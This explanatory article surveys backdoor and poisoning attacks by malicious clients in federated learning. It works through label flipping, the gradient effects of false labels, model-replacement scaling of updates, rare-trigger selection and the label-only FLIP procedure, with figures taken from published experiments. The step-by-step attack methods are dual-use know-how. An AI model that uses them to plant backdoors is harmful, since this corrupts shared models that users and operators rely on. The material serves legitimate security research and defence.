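# Label flipping and direct update poisoning by malicious clients in federated learning

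## What does a malicious client in federated learning control?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. Researchers introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. Google uses federated learning to train the next-word suggestions of its Gboard keyboard, Apple has used it for Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to predict credit risk.

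Federated learning is attractive for privacy because typed messages or medical scans never leave the phone or the hospital. This also means the operator has very little means of checking what a client did. A client under an attacker's control can train exactly as instructed on examples with false labels, or ignore the instructions and send back whatever numbers the attacker chooses. Both attacks can plant hidden behaviour in the shared model, and how far they differ in power depends on what happens during a round of training.

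### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into five steps. The server selects some clients that meet its conditions, which for a phone may include being idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Those clients download the current shared model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, typically making a few passes of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error on small batches of examples. The server combines the results, then applies the combined change to the shared model. Training on phones usually takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

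What a client sends back is its update, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the averaging step as

$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right)$$

Here $G^{t}$ is the shared model at round $t$, written as a list of weights, $n$ is the total number of clients, and $m$ is the number taking part in the round. $L_i^{t+1}$ is client $i$'s model after local training, so the bracketed term is that client's update. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the new shared model is the average of the local models.

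Each client's update is scaled by $\eta/n$ before it enters the shared model. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, there were 100 clients, ten per round, and $\eta = 1$. Their word-prediction experiments had about 80,000 clients, a hundred per round, and $\eta = 800$. The factor was a hundredth in both cases, so a malicious update of ordinary size has little effect alongside the others. An attacker who can write the update directly can compensate by multiplying it by a hundred first, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement.

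An aggregation rule is the formula the server uses to combine updates. The usual rule is averaging, often weighted to give clients with more data more influence. The server relies on each client to report how much data it has. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a malicious client can therefore gain influence by lying about the size of its data set.

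A client's influence also depends on the kind of federation. In cross-device training, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round. If it picks 2,000 out of 100 million phones in each of 5,000 rounds, a lone attacker's phone has roughly a one in ten chance of taking part even once. In cross-silo training, the clients are two to a hundred institutions, such as banks or hospitals, and normally all of them take part in every round, so a single dishonest hospital can adjust its attack as training goes on.

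### What the server cannot see

Clients' data differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the standard benchmark datasets. One contains handwritten characters divided by writer, and the writers differ in their handwriting and in how many samples they have. Another contains tweets divided by user, with short, noisy texts and an uneven mix of labels. Researchers who start from an ordinary dataset imitate this by splitting it unevenly among clients, sometimes so unevenly that each client holds only two kinds of digit.

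Differences between clients' data make malicious updates harder to detect. Honest clients with unusual data also produce unusual updates, so an unusual update is weak evidence of bad intent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server has to accept such updates, because learning from varied and even low-quality data is the main reason for using federated learning.

Often the server cannot see individual updates. Because updates can leak information about the data used to compute them, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of a round's updates. The operator then cannot spot a strange update or trace one to its sender. Secure aggregation also makes many defences harder to use, because they sort updates or compare them with one another, and the protocol is suited to computing sums. Avent and colleagues report a workable approximation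 for one such rule, the geometric median, and say that secure aggregation can be combined with limits on the size of each update if clients supply cryptographic proofs that they kept within the limit. They consider the question unsettled for aggregation rules in general.

### Backdoors and untargeted attacks

A model with a backdoor gives the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and behaves normally on the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and made a word predictor suggest a chosen word, such as a brand name, after a chosen sentence opening. These are ordinary inputs that an innocent user might supply. Other backdoors respond to an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, which someone has to add to the image when the model is in use.

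The attack success rate of a backdoor attack is the share of backdoor test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, or $|\{x \in B : f(x) = \tau\}| / |B|$, where $B$ is the set of backdoor test inputs, $f$ is the model and $\tau$ is the attacker's output. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. A backdoor attack has worked only if both are high, since a model that outputs $\tau$ for every input has a perfect attack success rate but is useless for its main task.

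Attack success rates can be misleading. A tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs in ten classes, are birds. If the tester leaves these in, a sound model will call about 10% of trigger-stamped pictures birds, so a 10% success rate means the attack failed. The test inputs can also come from very few photographs. For the green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three.

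An untargeted attack aims instead to lower the model's accuracy in general. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studies only this kind, partly because it affects every user and partly because a modest loss may escape notice. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%. Avent and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two aims is not sharp, since an attack on a feature that occurs in every input is untargeted in effect. But evidence about one kind of attack does not apply to the other. A backdoor requires only a narrow change that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone, and Avent and colleagues note that it may need fewer malicious clients and that defences against untargeted attacks often fail to stop it.

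### Two things called label flipping

Label flipping means giving training examples wrong labels, and the phrase covers two rather different practices.

A malicious client can flip the labels on its training data. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) gives the example of clients that relabel all their handwritten 1s as 7s, without changing the images, to try to make the shared model read every 1 as a 7. A common untargeted version reverses the order of the classes, so that with ten digits 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8 and so on.

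The other practice plants a backdoor by changing the label only on inputs that carry a trigger or belong to a narrow category. The attacker can stamp a small mark on a few images and label them as birds, or leave the pixels unchanged and relabel only the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found just 30 green cars in CIFAR-10. The client also trains on correctly labeled images so that the model behaves normally on other inputs.

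The backdoor survey by Nguyen and colleagues counts some class-to-class flips, such as labeling all dogs as cats, as backdoors. The narrower use of the term, which excludes these flips, seems better here because a model that misreads every 1 loses about a tenth of its accuracy on digits, which any routine test will show, while a model that misreads green cars loses almost nothing on an ordinary test.

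### Why false labels cost the attacker nothing

When a company gathers its training data in one place, people can inspect it. Some poisoning research therefore assumes that the attacker cannot change labels, because a checking process certifies that each example belongs to its class. Attacks under this assumption, called clean-label attacks, must rely on subtle changes to correctly labeled examples, which seriously limits the attacker.

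In federated learning, the data and labels stay on the client, and the server receives neither. The usual defenses, which filter out suspicious examples or remove the parts of a trained model that stay inactive on clean data, need access to the clients' data or to similar data. A malicious client can therefore mislabel its examples freely, and every serious attacker can be expected to do so.

Control of the computation, rather than the honesty of the labels, separates a strong attacker from a weak one. Avent and colleagues suggest exploring cryptographic proofs that a phone ran the prescribed program on its stored examples. Such a proof would rule out a fabricated update, but not a correctly computed update from 30 green cars labeled as birds.

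### The ladder of control

An attacker can control a client to different degrees. The weakest attacker controls only the labels, like a phone owner who tags his own photos wrongly.

An attacker who also controls the inputs can stamp triggers on images, add examples from elsewhere and choose how many examples the client holds. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that more label-flipped data produces a larger update, and they assume that a client could hold up to a hundred times as much data as the average client. The attacker can therefore influence the size of the update without touching the client's software. Attacks that change only the data, while the client trains as instructed, are called data poisoning.

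An attacker who also controls the training settings can change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, or the loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, malicious clients made six passes with a learning rate that started at 0.05 and fell, while honest clients made two passes at 0.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also added a term to the loss that penalised looking abnormal to the server.

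An attacker with the most control writes the update itself and can send any list of numbers of the right length. This is called update poisoning, or model poisoning in much of the literature. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes crafted updates that damage the model even though their values and their distances from honest updates are plausible.

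Different authors divide these levels of control differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only replace the client's data; white-box attackers, who can also change training parameters; and full-box attackers, who can replace the training procedure. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' best-known comparison, the baseline they call data poisoning is a client that trains on backdoor examples. As they describe it, the attacker can also change the learning rate and the number of training passes, which is, strictly speaking, more control than a data-only attacker has.

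An attacker who controls more of a client tends to know more about the model. Avent and colleagues treat the attacker as able to inspect the shared model, because the server sends it to every participating client. Shejwalkar and colleagues limit this access to an attacker who has broken into the device. The app uses a separate copy of the model from the one being trained, so someone who only feeds the app false data learns nothing about the model in training. Both claims are correct, since they concern different attackers.

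### Why the best crafted update is never the weaker attack

Each degree of control includes the one below it. An attacker who controls inputs and labels can leave the inputs unchanged. One who controls the training settings can keep the prescribed ones, and one who writes the update can run the prescribed program on falsified data and send the result unchanged.

An attacker who writes its update directly can do at least as well as one who controls only its training data. Let $T(G, D)$ be the update that the prescribed program computes from the shared model $G$ and a data set $D$. The data-only attacker can send only $T(G, D)$, for any $D$ it can assemble. An attacker who writes the update can send any vector, including all of those, so its best result cannot be worse. This also holds for attacks over many rounds, because the attacker can imitate the data-only client in each round. It holds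 for any aggregation rule, as long as the server judges clients only by the updates they send.

Avent and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both conclude that data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning. This means the best update attack is at least as strong as the best data-only attack, but experiments rarely include the best attack. A poorly crafted update, such as one so large that the server discards it, can be much less effective than a careful data-only attack. If mislabeled data outperforms a crafted update in a study, a better crafted update was possible. The comparison also assumes that both attackers control the same clients. In practice, a data-only attacker may control more, because falsifying data takes far less access than breaking into devices.

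Update poisoning can produce any update that data poisoning can, but this does not prove that it is strictly stronger. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) says only that data poisoning may be strictly weaker, and Avent and colleagues conjectured a provable difference but knew of no formal statement of one. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a small example of a difference. The function that returns the larger of two numbers has a gradient of 0 or 1 with respect to each, whatever the data, so no falsified example can produce a gradient of 5, but an attacker who writes the update can enter one. Data poisoning therefore cannot produce some updates, but an attacker may not need them, and the two attacks have been proved equivalent under certain conditions.

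### Two ways to measure the gap

The capability gap is how much more update poisoning achieves than a data-only attack. One measure is the difference in attack success rate when both attackers control the same share of clients, called the malicious fraction. Another compares how many clients each attacker needs to reach a given success rate.

In word-prediction experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious clients out of about 80,000 were enough for 50% success on the backdoor with crafted updates. The paper's introduction says data poisoning needed 400 clients, or 50 times as many, but its results section gives 2.5% of all clients, which would be about 2,000, or 250 times as many. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. For image classification, it reports that 1% of clients sending crafted updates matched 20% of clients using poisoned data.

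Neither measure is enough alone. The difference in success is zero when both attacks fail and when both succeed completely, so a researcher can make it look small by choosing which fraction of malicious clients to test. The ratio depends on the target success rate and is undefined if the data-only attack never reaches that rate. This happened when Bagdasaryan and colleagues let a single malicious client take part in a single round. The crafted update raised success to almost 100% immediately, while poisoned data failed to introduce the backdoor.

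The malicious fraction can mean the share of all clients that are malicious or the share in a single round. If one of 100 clients is malicious and each round selects ten, that client is 1% of the population. It takes part in one round in ten on average, and makes up 10% of the clients in that round. If eight of 80,000 clients are malicious and each round selects 100, one malicious client is selected every 100 rounds on average.

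Comparisons can also confuse the attacker's means with the attacker's goal. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Its model-poisoning group consists of eight attacks that try to lower accuracy, while its data-poisoning results pool seven attacks that try to produce a chosen wrong output. Only two of those seven, class-to-class label flipping and a stamped trigger, work through data alone. The paper also classes the other five as hybrids, which combine false data with tampering in the training or the update. An average over all seven therefore describes backdoors and other targeted attacks in general and does not measure what mislabeled data can do.

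## How does mislabeled local data plant a backdoor in the shared model?

An attacker limited to altering its training data affects the shared model only through the gradients that the falsified examples produce. The attack's strength therefore depends on how the false labels change those gradients and how much of that change remains after averaging with the honest clients' updates.

### Mixing false labels with true ones

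A client that trained only on green cars labeled as birds would probably send back a model that calls every car a bird, and perhaps many other things too. The attacker avoids this by mixing the mislabeled images with correctly labeled ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 green cars into each batch of 64 images and left the other 44 correctly labeled. The malicious client had 640 ordinary images, the same number as an honest client, and only 27 green cars, so each green car appeared about seven times in every pass over the data. Adding slight random noise to the green car images helped the model generalise to green cars it had not seen.

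While preparing a crafted update, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only five poisoned images per batch to plant a backdoor triggered by a stamped pixel pattern, but they also needed 20,000 correctly labeled images. With fewer correctly labeled images, the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. A client that can only poison its data would presumably have the same problem.

For word prediction, the malicious client kept its own text but replaced the end of each training sequence with the trigger sentence and the chosen last word, so the same ending followed many different beginnings. The attackers also computed the loss only at that last word, which a client cannot do by changing its data.

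*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes a federated attack that uses matched pairs of images. The malicious client holds a photograph with its true label, and a copy with one attribute realistically edited and the attacker's label attached. The two pictures differ only in that attribute, so it must account for the change of label.

### What a wrong label does to the gradient

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class from a list of features that the earlier layers extract, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeled class. For a batch of $n$ examples, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, write the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's weights $W$ as

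$$g_W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i - e_{y_i}\right)h_i^{\top}$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$, $p_i$ is the vector of the model's class probabilities, and $e_{y_i}$ has a one in the label's position and zeros elsewhere. Each class has its own row of weights, and the example's features enter that row multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is the model's probability for the class, minus one if the class is the label.

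Take a green car that the shared model already recognises:

| Class | Model's probability | Coefficient if the label is "car" | Coefficient if the label is "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Bird | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Other eight classes together | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training moves the weights against the gradient. With the true label, this picture changes the weights almost not at all. With the false label, the weights for car move away from the picture's features and the weights for bird move toward them, and the change at the car output is about 32 times as large as with the true label. The other eight outputs get the same small change with either label. Earlier layers receive their gradient through the same difference $p_i - e_{y_i}$, so they also shift toward features that the last layer classifies as bird. The client's update therefore tends to have unusually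 large changes in the rows for car and bird, a pattern that some detectors check for.

Training on the mislabeled green car also changes the scores of other images. One training step on that car alone, with learning rate $\lambda$, raises the bird score of an image with features $h'$ relative to its car score by about $1.96\,\lambda\,(h \cdot h')$. Ordinary cars share many features with green ones, so their scores also shift toward bird. The correctly labeled cars in the batch stop this shift, because their coefficients grow as soon as the model starts to misclassify them and push the scores back toward car. After many batches, the remaining effect is mainly along the difference between the features of green cars and those of other cars.

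The mislabeled pictures change the weights less as the model learns the false label. Once the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 on the green car, the coefficients have shrunk to about 0.01, and further passes over the same pictures hardly move the weights. A client that trains as instructed therefore cannot make its update arbitrarily large by repeating its false labels.

### One hundredth of the change

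In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, averaging shrinks each client's change to a hundredth of its size. To illustrate the effect on a backdoor with invented but plausible numbers, suppose the shared model scores a green car 5 points higher as a car than as a bird. If only those two classes mattered, bird would have a probability of 0.7%. The malicious client trains until bird leads by 5 points, which raises bird's probability to 99.3%. Averaging reduces this 10-point shift to 0.1 points, so in the new shared model bird still trails by 4.9 points, with a probability of 0.74%.

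So a backdoor that works almost perfectly on the client has all but vanished from the shared model. (The calculation treats scores as proportional to weights. This is exact when only the last layer trains and a rough approximation otherwise.)

The attacker can repeat the attack each time the server selects its client. The client trains the current shared model until bird has a 5-point lead, and its update moves the shared model a hundredth of the remaining distance toward that lead. Even if honest clients' updates never undid this progress, bird would draw level only after 69 contributions. A single malicious client, selected about once in ten rounds, would need about 690 rounds. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, an average round includes two of them, and bird draws level after about 35 rounds.

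Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their experiments for only 100 rounds, which helps explain why attackers who only poisoned their data needed so many more clients than attackers who scaled up their updates. The data-only attack also weakened sharply when more clients took part in each round, while the scaled attack was unaffected.

### Honest rounds overwrite the backdoor

The calculation so far leaves out the honest clients, whose training counteracts the backdoor. If an honest client has a green car labeled car and receives a model with a working backdoor that gives bird 0.99, the coefficients are about 0.99 for bird and −0.99 for car, nearly the reverse of the attacker's. The better the backdoor works, the stronger the correction from any correctly labeled green car. Honest clients without green cars produce no direct correction, but their training still shifts weights that the backdoor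 relies on.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare the loss of a backdoor to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses one task while it trains on another. The shared model trains on its main task in every round, but on the backdoor only when the server selects the attacker. They tested how long backdoors last using crafted updates. Backdoors inserted very early in training disappeared quickly, because honest clients are still learning common patterns at that stage and their similar updates add up to a large change. Near the end, honest updates mostly reflect quirks of local data and cancel out, so a backdoor inserted then tended to last a long time.

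A rough model of the contest is useful here. Let malicious clients close a fraction $a$ of the distance to a 5-point lead for bird in each round, and let honest clients close a fraction $b$ of the distance back to a 5-point lead for car. Bird's lead then settles at

$$5\,\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

This is positive only if $a$ is greater than $b$. Dilution keeps $a$ small, so an attacker who controls few clients and can only change their data has to look for inputs on which $b$ is even smaller.

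### Flipping a whole class

Class-to-class flipping is the worst choice by that standard, because honest clients usually hold many correctly labeled examples of the class under attack. Researchers tested this version early and thoroughly, but their results cover whole classes and provide no direct evidence about triggers or narrow categories such as green cars.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues split the images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) evenly among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients and averaged their models. Between 2% and 50% of all clients were malicious. Each malicious client relabeled all its images of one class as another, for example dogs as cats, and otherwise trained as instructed. The researchers measured the damage by source-class recall, the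 share of test images of the attacked class that the model still classified correctly.

With 30% of clients malicious, recall for dogs fell to 19.7%, and at 40% it reached zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, partly because a model that favours "cat" classifies more real cats correctly. The attack was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where recall for coats was still 58.2% with 30% of clients malicious. With 10% malicious, the three class pairs tested on CIFAR-10 each lost a little over six points of source-class recall, while the uninvolved classes together changed by at most 0.34 points. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that such an attack would be much harder to notice in a model with a hundred or more classes.

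It is less clear which classes are easiest to flip. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack based on the intuition that flipping works best between classes with similar features. Tolpegin and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared pairs of classes by how often an unattacked model confused them. The model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, but flipping airplanes to birds usually did more damage.

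The timing results show dilution and forgetting together. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered to roughly the recall of an unattacked one, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer. When they took part only from round 75 onward, recall fluctuated with the number of malicious clients in each round. Final recall depended on who took part last. If the final round included at least one malicious client, source-class recall ended 12 points lower on average for CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower for Fashion-MNIST, than if the final round was entirely honest.

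When the server takes a plain average of five models, each client contributes a fifth of the result, compared with a hundredth in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, so one malicious client could do visible harm in a single round. But about a tenth of each honest client's data consisted of correctly labeled examples from the attacked class, so one round without malicious clients could undo most of the harm. An attacker therefore benefits if it can make its devices available more often than honest ones, which makes rounds without malicious clients rarer. In the experiments where at least 10% of clients were malicious, raising their availability late in training produced losses of more than 20 points.

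Perifanis and Pavlidis tested both class flipping and a stamped trigger on the same clients. They started from an image model trained to 97.5% accuracy on ten kinds of sketch and had ten clients train only its last layer for 50 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round. In one attack, the malicious clients relabeled all their circles as donuts. In the other, they stamped a 32-pixel pattern on a fifth of their images, all chosen from the non-donut images, and labeled the stamped images as donuts.

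| Malicious clients (of ten) | Share of all circles relabeled | Circles classed as donuts | Share of all images stamped | Stamped images classed as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Five malicious clients did worse than three at flipping circles because the random draw had given those five only 21.4% of the circles, and the honest clients held the rest. No honest client held stamped images, and the trigger's success rose steadily with the amount of stamped data, although stamped images never came near half of all the training images. With three or five malicious clients, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about half a point or less.

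These are single runs on a small federation, and the frozen layers made the trigger harder to learn because the last layer could use only features the model already had. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that the trigger's success rate was still rising at round 50. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, however, found that stamped training images alone never raised the success rate above 10%, the rate for a clean model. In the 2026 runs, each client contributed about a tenth of the average and took part in every round, so dilution and irregular selection did little to weaken the attack.

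### Choosing what to mislabel

Honest clients' data never directly contradict an artificial pattern, but someone must stamp the pattern on the input when the model is in use, and the network must learn to detect it. A natural feature such as a car's green colour avoids both requirements, but honest clients may also have images of green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged the data so that only the attacker had such images. They say that the attack still works when honest clients hold similar images, but that the shared model forgets it faster.

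Even with that arrangement, cars in front of a vertically striped wall made a more durable backdoor than green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the honest clients' pictures more closely, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner. They did not test this explanation separately, though it agrees with the gradient argument.

The same pattern appears in text, where backdoors triggered by common wording, such as "like driving", faded faster than those triggered by unusual wording. One reason is that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of the word predictor's weights, and each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own data. Honest training therefore rarely changed the weights that a rare sentence depended on.

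Rare triggers also took smaller updates to install. To make the predictor complete a restaurant sentence with "delicious", the attacker needed an update half as large if the preceding word was "tastes" rather than "is", which is hundreds of times more common in the data.

The edge-case attack exploits this. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* describes the attacker as aiming false labels at the tail of the data distribution, the kinds of example that few clients hold. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), another survey, reports that the effect can last longer than that of simple label flipping. In the rough model above, $b$ is small because hardly any honest client has an example that counteracts the false labels. A backdoor on rare inputs has limited reach, since it seldom triggers unless someone supplies those inputs deliberately.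 It can still seriously harm the people whose data are rare, and the survey gives autonomous driving as a setting where that matters.

### Can the labels alone do it?

Flipped labels alone can plant a backdoor that makes the shared model misclassify green cars, since the attacker relabels the images without changing any pixels. Planting a backdoor is harder when its trigger is an artificial pattern that appears in no training image. Until recently, most researchers thought that this kind of backdoor required altered images.

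*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a trigger that some clean images already contain. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the pixels in one corner of each training image and relabels the 5% with the highest sums as one class. The network learns to associate the corner pattern with that class. On CIFAR-10, a standard convolutional network assigned 89.9% of test images that naturally had the pattern to the attacker's class, compared with about 10% before the attack. When other images were slightly edited to add the pattern, the network assigned 48.2% of them to that class.

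Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, let the attacker fix the trigger in advance. Their attack, FLIP, has the following steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on data with an ordinary backdoor, stamped images included, and saves their weights along the way.
2. Starting from a saved point $\theta_k$, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the expert's poisoned batch and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the clean versions of the images with adjustable labels and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker tunes the labels to minimise $\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2 / \|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2$, so that clean images with odd labels push the weights where stamped images would have pushed them.
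3. The tuned labels are mixtures of classes. The attacker picks the examples where a wrong class most outweighs the right one and changes those labels outright.

Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. A recent replication, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), had more mixed results. With 1,500 labels changed, a faint wave pattern over the whole image reached 99.7%, in line with the published result, but a small high-contrast patch reached 32.4%, where Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. The patch result was a single run, but so large a gap means that the choice of trigger, or some detail of the set-up, matters a good deal. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) returns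 to natural features, uses a generative model to find suitable ones, and reports a loss of less than one point of ordinary accuracy.

All of these attacks poisoned a single pooled training set. No one appears to have published a federated test of a label-only attack with an artificial trigger, and the pooled results do not carry over easily. FLIP chooses which labels to change from the whole dataset. If CIFAR-10 is split evenly among 100 clients, each has 500 images, about 50 of them trucks. In the attack that makes the model classify trucks as deer, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on truck images, about as many trucks as 26 clients would hold in total. The attack also depends on the victim's training closely following the expert's path, and averaging with honest clients would pull it off that path every round.

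A client that controls its own images has little reason to accept the limits of a label-only attack, since it can stamp the trigger on the images directly. Label-only attacks are more plausible when outsiders supply the labels, as when a hospital in a federation sends its scans to an annotation firm. The hospital would then train honestly on labels that someone else had chosen, and in a federation of five or ten institutions its update would make up far more than a hundredth of the aggregate.

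## How much does writing the update directly add when the server averages?

An attacker who writes the update can scale it up before sending it to undo the dilution from averaging, which an attacker who controls only the training data cannot do. Under plain averaging, this attack, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement, accounts for most of the measured difference between direct update poisoning and label flipping.

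### Solving the averaging formula for one update

Suppose the attacker has trained a model $X$ that contains the backdoor and still does well on its main task, and wants the next shared model to be $X$. Call the malicious client $k$. Putting $X$ in place of the new shared model in the averaging formula, and writing the malicious client's term separately, gives

$$X = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\left(L_k^{t+1}-G^{t}\right) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\neq k}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\right)$$

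Solving for the update that client $k$ has to send gives

$$L_k^{t+1}-G^{t} = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X-G^{t}\right)-\sum_{i\neq k}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\right)$$

The attacker can compute the first term on the right because it has both $X$ and the shared model. It cannot compute the sum, because the other clients are training at the same time and send their updates only to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues drop the sum, arguing that honest updates nearly cancel when the shared model is close to convergence.

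The honest updates nearly cancel because, once the model has converged, honest training averaged over all clients no longer moves it. Training on any single client's data still does. For example, a client with many trucks and few frogs shifts the weights in a different direction from a client with many frogs and few trucks. The cancellation is partial because each round includes only some of the clients. If nine honest updates have similar lengths and unrelated directions, their sum is about three times as long as one of them (the square root of nine), compared with nine times as long if they all pointed the same way. The server then multiplies the sum by a hundredth, so the honest clients together shift the new model by about 3% of the length of one honest update.

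Early in training honest updates do not cancel in this way, but even then dropping the sum costs the attacker less than one might expect. If client $k$ sends only $\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G^{t})$, the new shared model is

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\neq k}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^{t}\right)$$

The resulting global model is the attacker's model plus the step that the honest clients would have made anyway. The replacement works at any stage of training, but how quickly later honest rounds overwrite the backdoor depends on how far the model has converged.

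*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar attack and tests two ways to correct for the other clients' combined update, which the malicious client estimated from earlier rounds. Subtracting that estimate from the finished update, as the exact solution requires, made the attack less successful and disturbed the training of the shared model. Starting the malicious training from the point to which the other clients were likely to move the model worked better. With that correction, the shared model's confidence in the attacker's label was 0.82 at round 2, compared with 0.63 without it. By round 4 the two versions were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99.

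### What the factor does in the 100-client example

In the green-car illustration, averaging cut the malicious client's 10-point shift toward bird to 0.1 points. If the client multiplies its update by 100 before sending it, averaging leaves the full 10-point shift, and the next shared model gives bird a probability of 99.3%. The scaled update has the same effect as a hundred unscaled copies in a single round.

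The factor need not be exact. In the illustration, a factor of 80 would still give bird a 3-point lead and a probability of about 95%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the factor for a word-prediction backdoor, which reached 100% success at the full value of 100. Smaller values also had high success, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

The factor $n/\eta$ is the inverse of the weight the server gives one update, and that weight varies widely between experiments. A rule that picks a single update instead of averaging gives it a weight of one, so the attacker doesn't need to scale. The last column of the table gives the number of unscaled contributions the green-car illustration would need for bird to tie with car, if honest clients' updates did not counteract them.

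| How the server combines updates | Weight of one update | Factor for full replacement | Unscaled contributions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clients, ten per round, $\eta = 1$ (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | 1/100 | 100 | 69 |
| Plain average of ten updates (Bhagoji and colleagues) | 1/10 | 10 | 7 |
| Plain average of five updates | 1/5 | 5 | 4 |

A small weight, as in the table, mainly delays a data-only attack rather than defeating it, because the weight applies to honest updates too. In the rough model of the contest between malicious and honest clients, a smaller weight shrinks both $a$, the fraction of the distance that malicious clients close per round, and $b$, the fraction that honest clients close in the other direction. Their ratio, which determines where bird's lead settles, stays about the same. The delay still matters a lot in an experiment that stops after 100 rounds. Scaling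 does change the ratio, because it raises $a$ to one in any round that includes the attacker and leaves $b$ unchanged.

### One scaled update, and many unscaled ones

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with backdoors in image and word-prediction tasks. They divided the CIFAR-10 images unevenly among the 100 clients. In the word-prediction task, each client was a Reddit user with between 150 and 500 posts in one month, which left 83,293 clients with an average of 247 posts each.

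In the single-shot test, the malicious client attacked in one round, after five ordinary rounds and before 95 more. The scaled update succeeded immediately without reducing main-task accuracy, while poisoned data failed. Even a poor backdoor, which made the predictor complete "like driving" with a brand of car, remained effective for more than 20 rounds after the attack. A single update could also insert ten word-prediction backdoors. Each immediately reached at least 90% success, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

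A single-shot attack is a fair test of model replacement but not of data poisoning, which builds up a backdoor slowly. In a more informative experiment, the server chose clients at random, and average success over 100 rounds was measured for increasing shares of clients under the attacker's control. This experiment produced the CIFAR-10 figure of 1% of clients for model replacement against 20% for data poisoning. With 1% of clients, a scaled backdoor has to survive only about ten honest rounds before the attacker can submit another malicious update.

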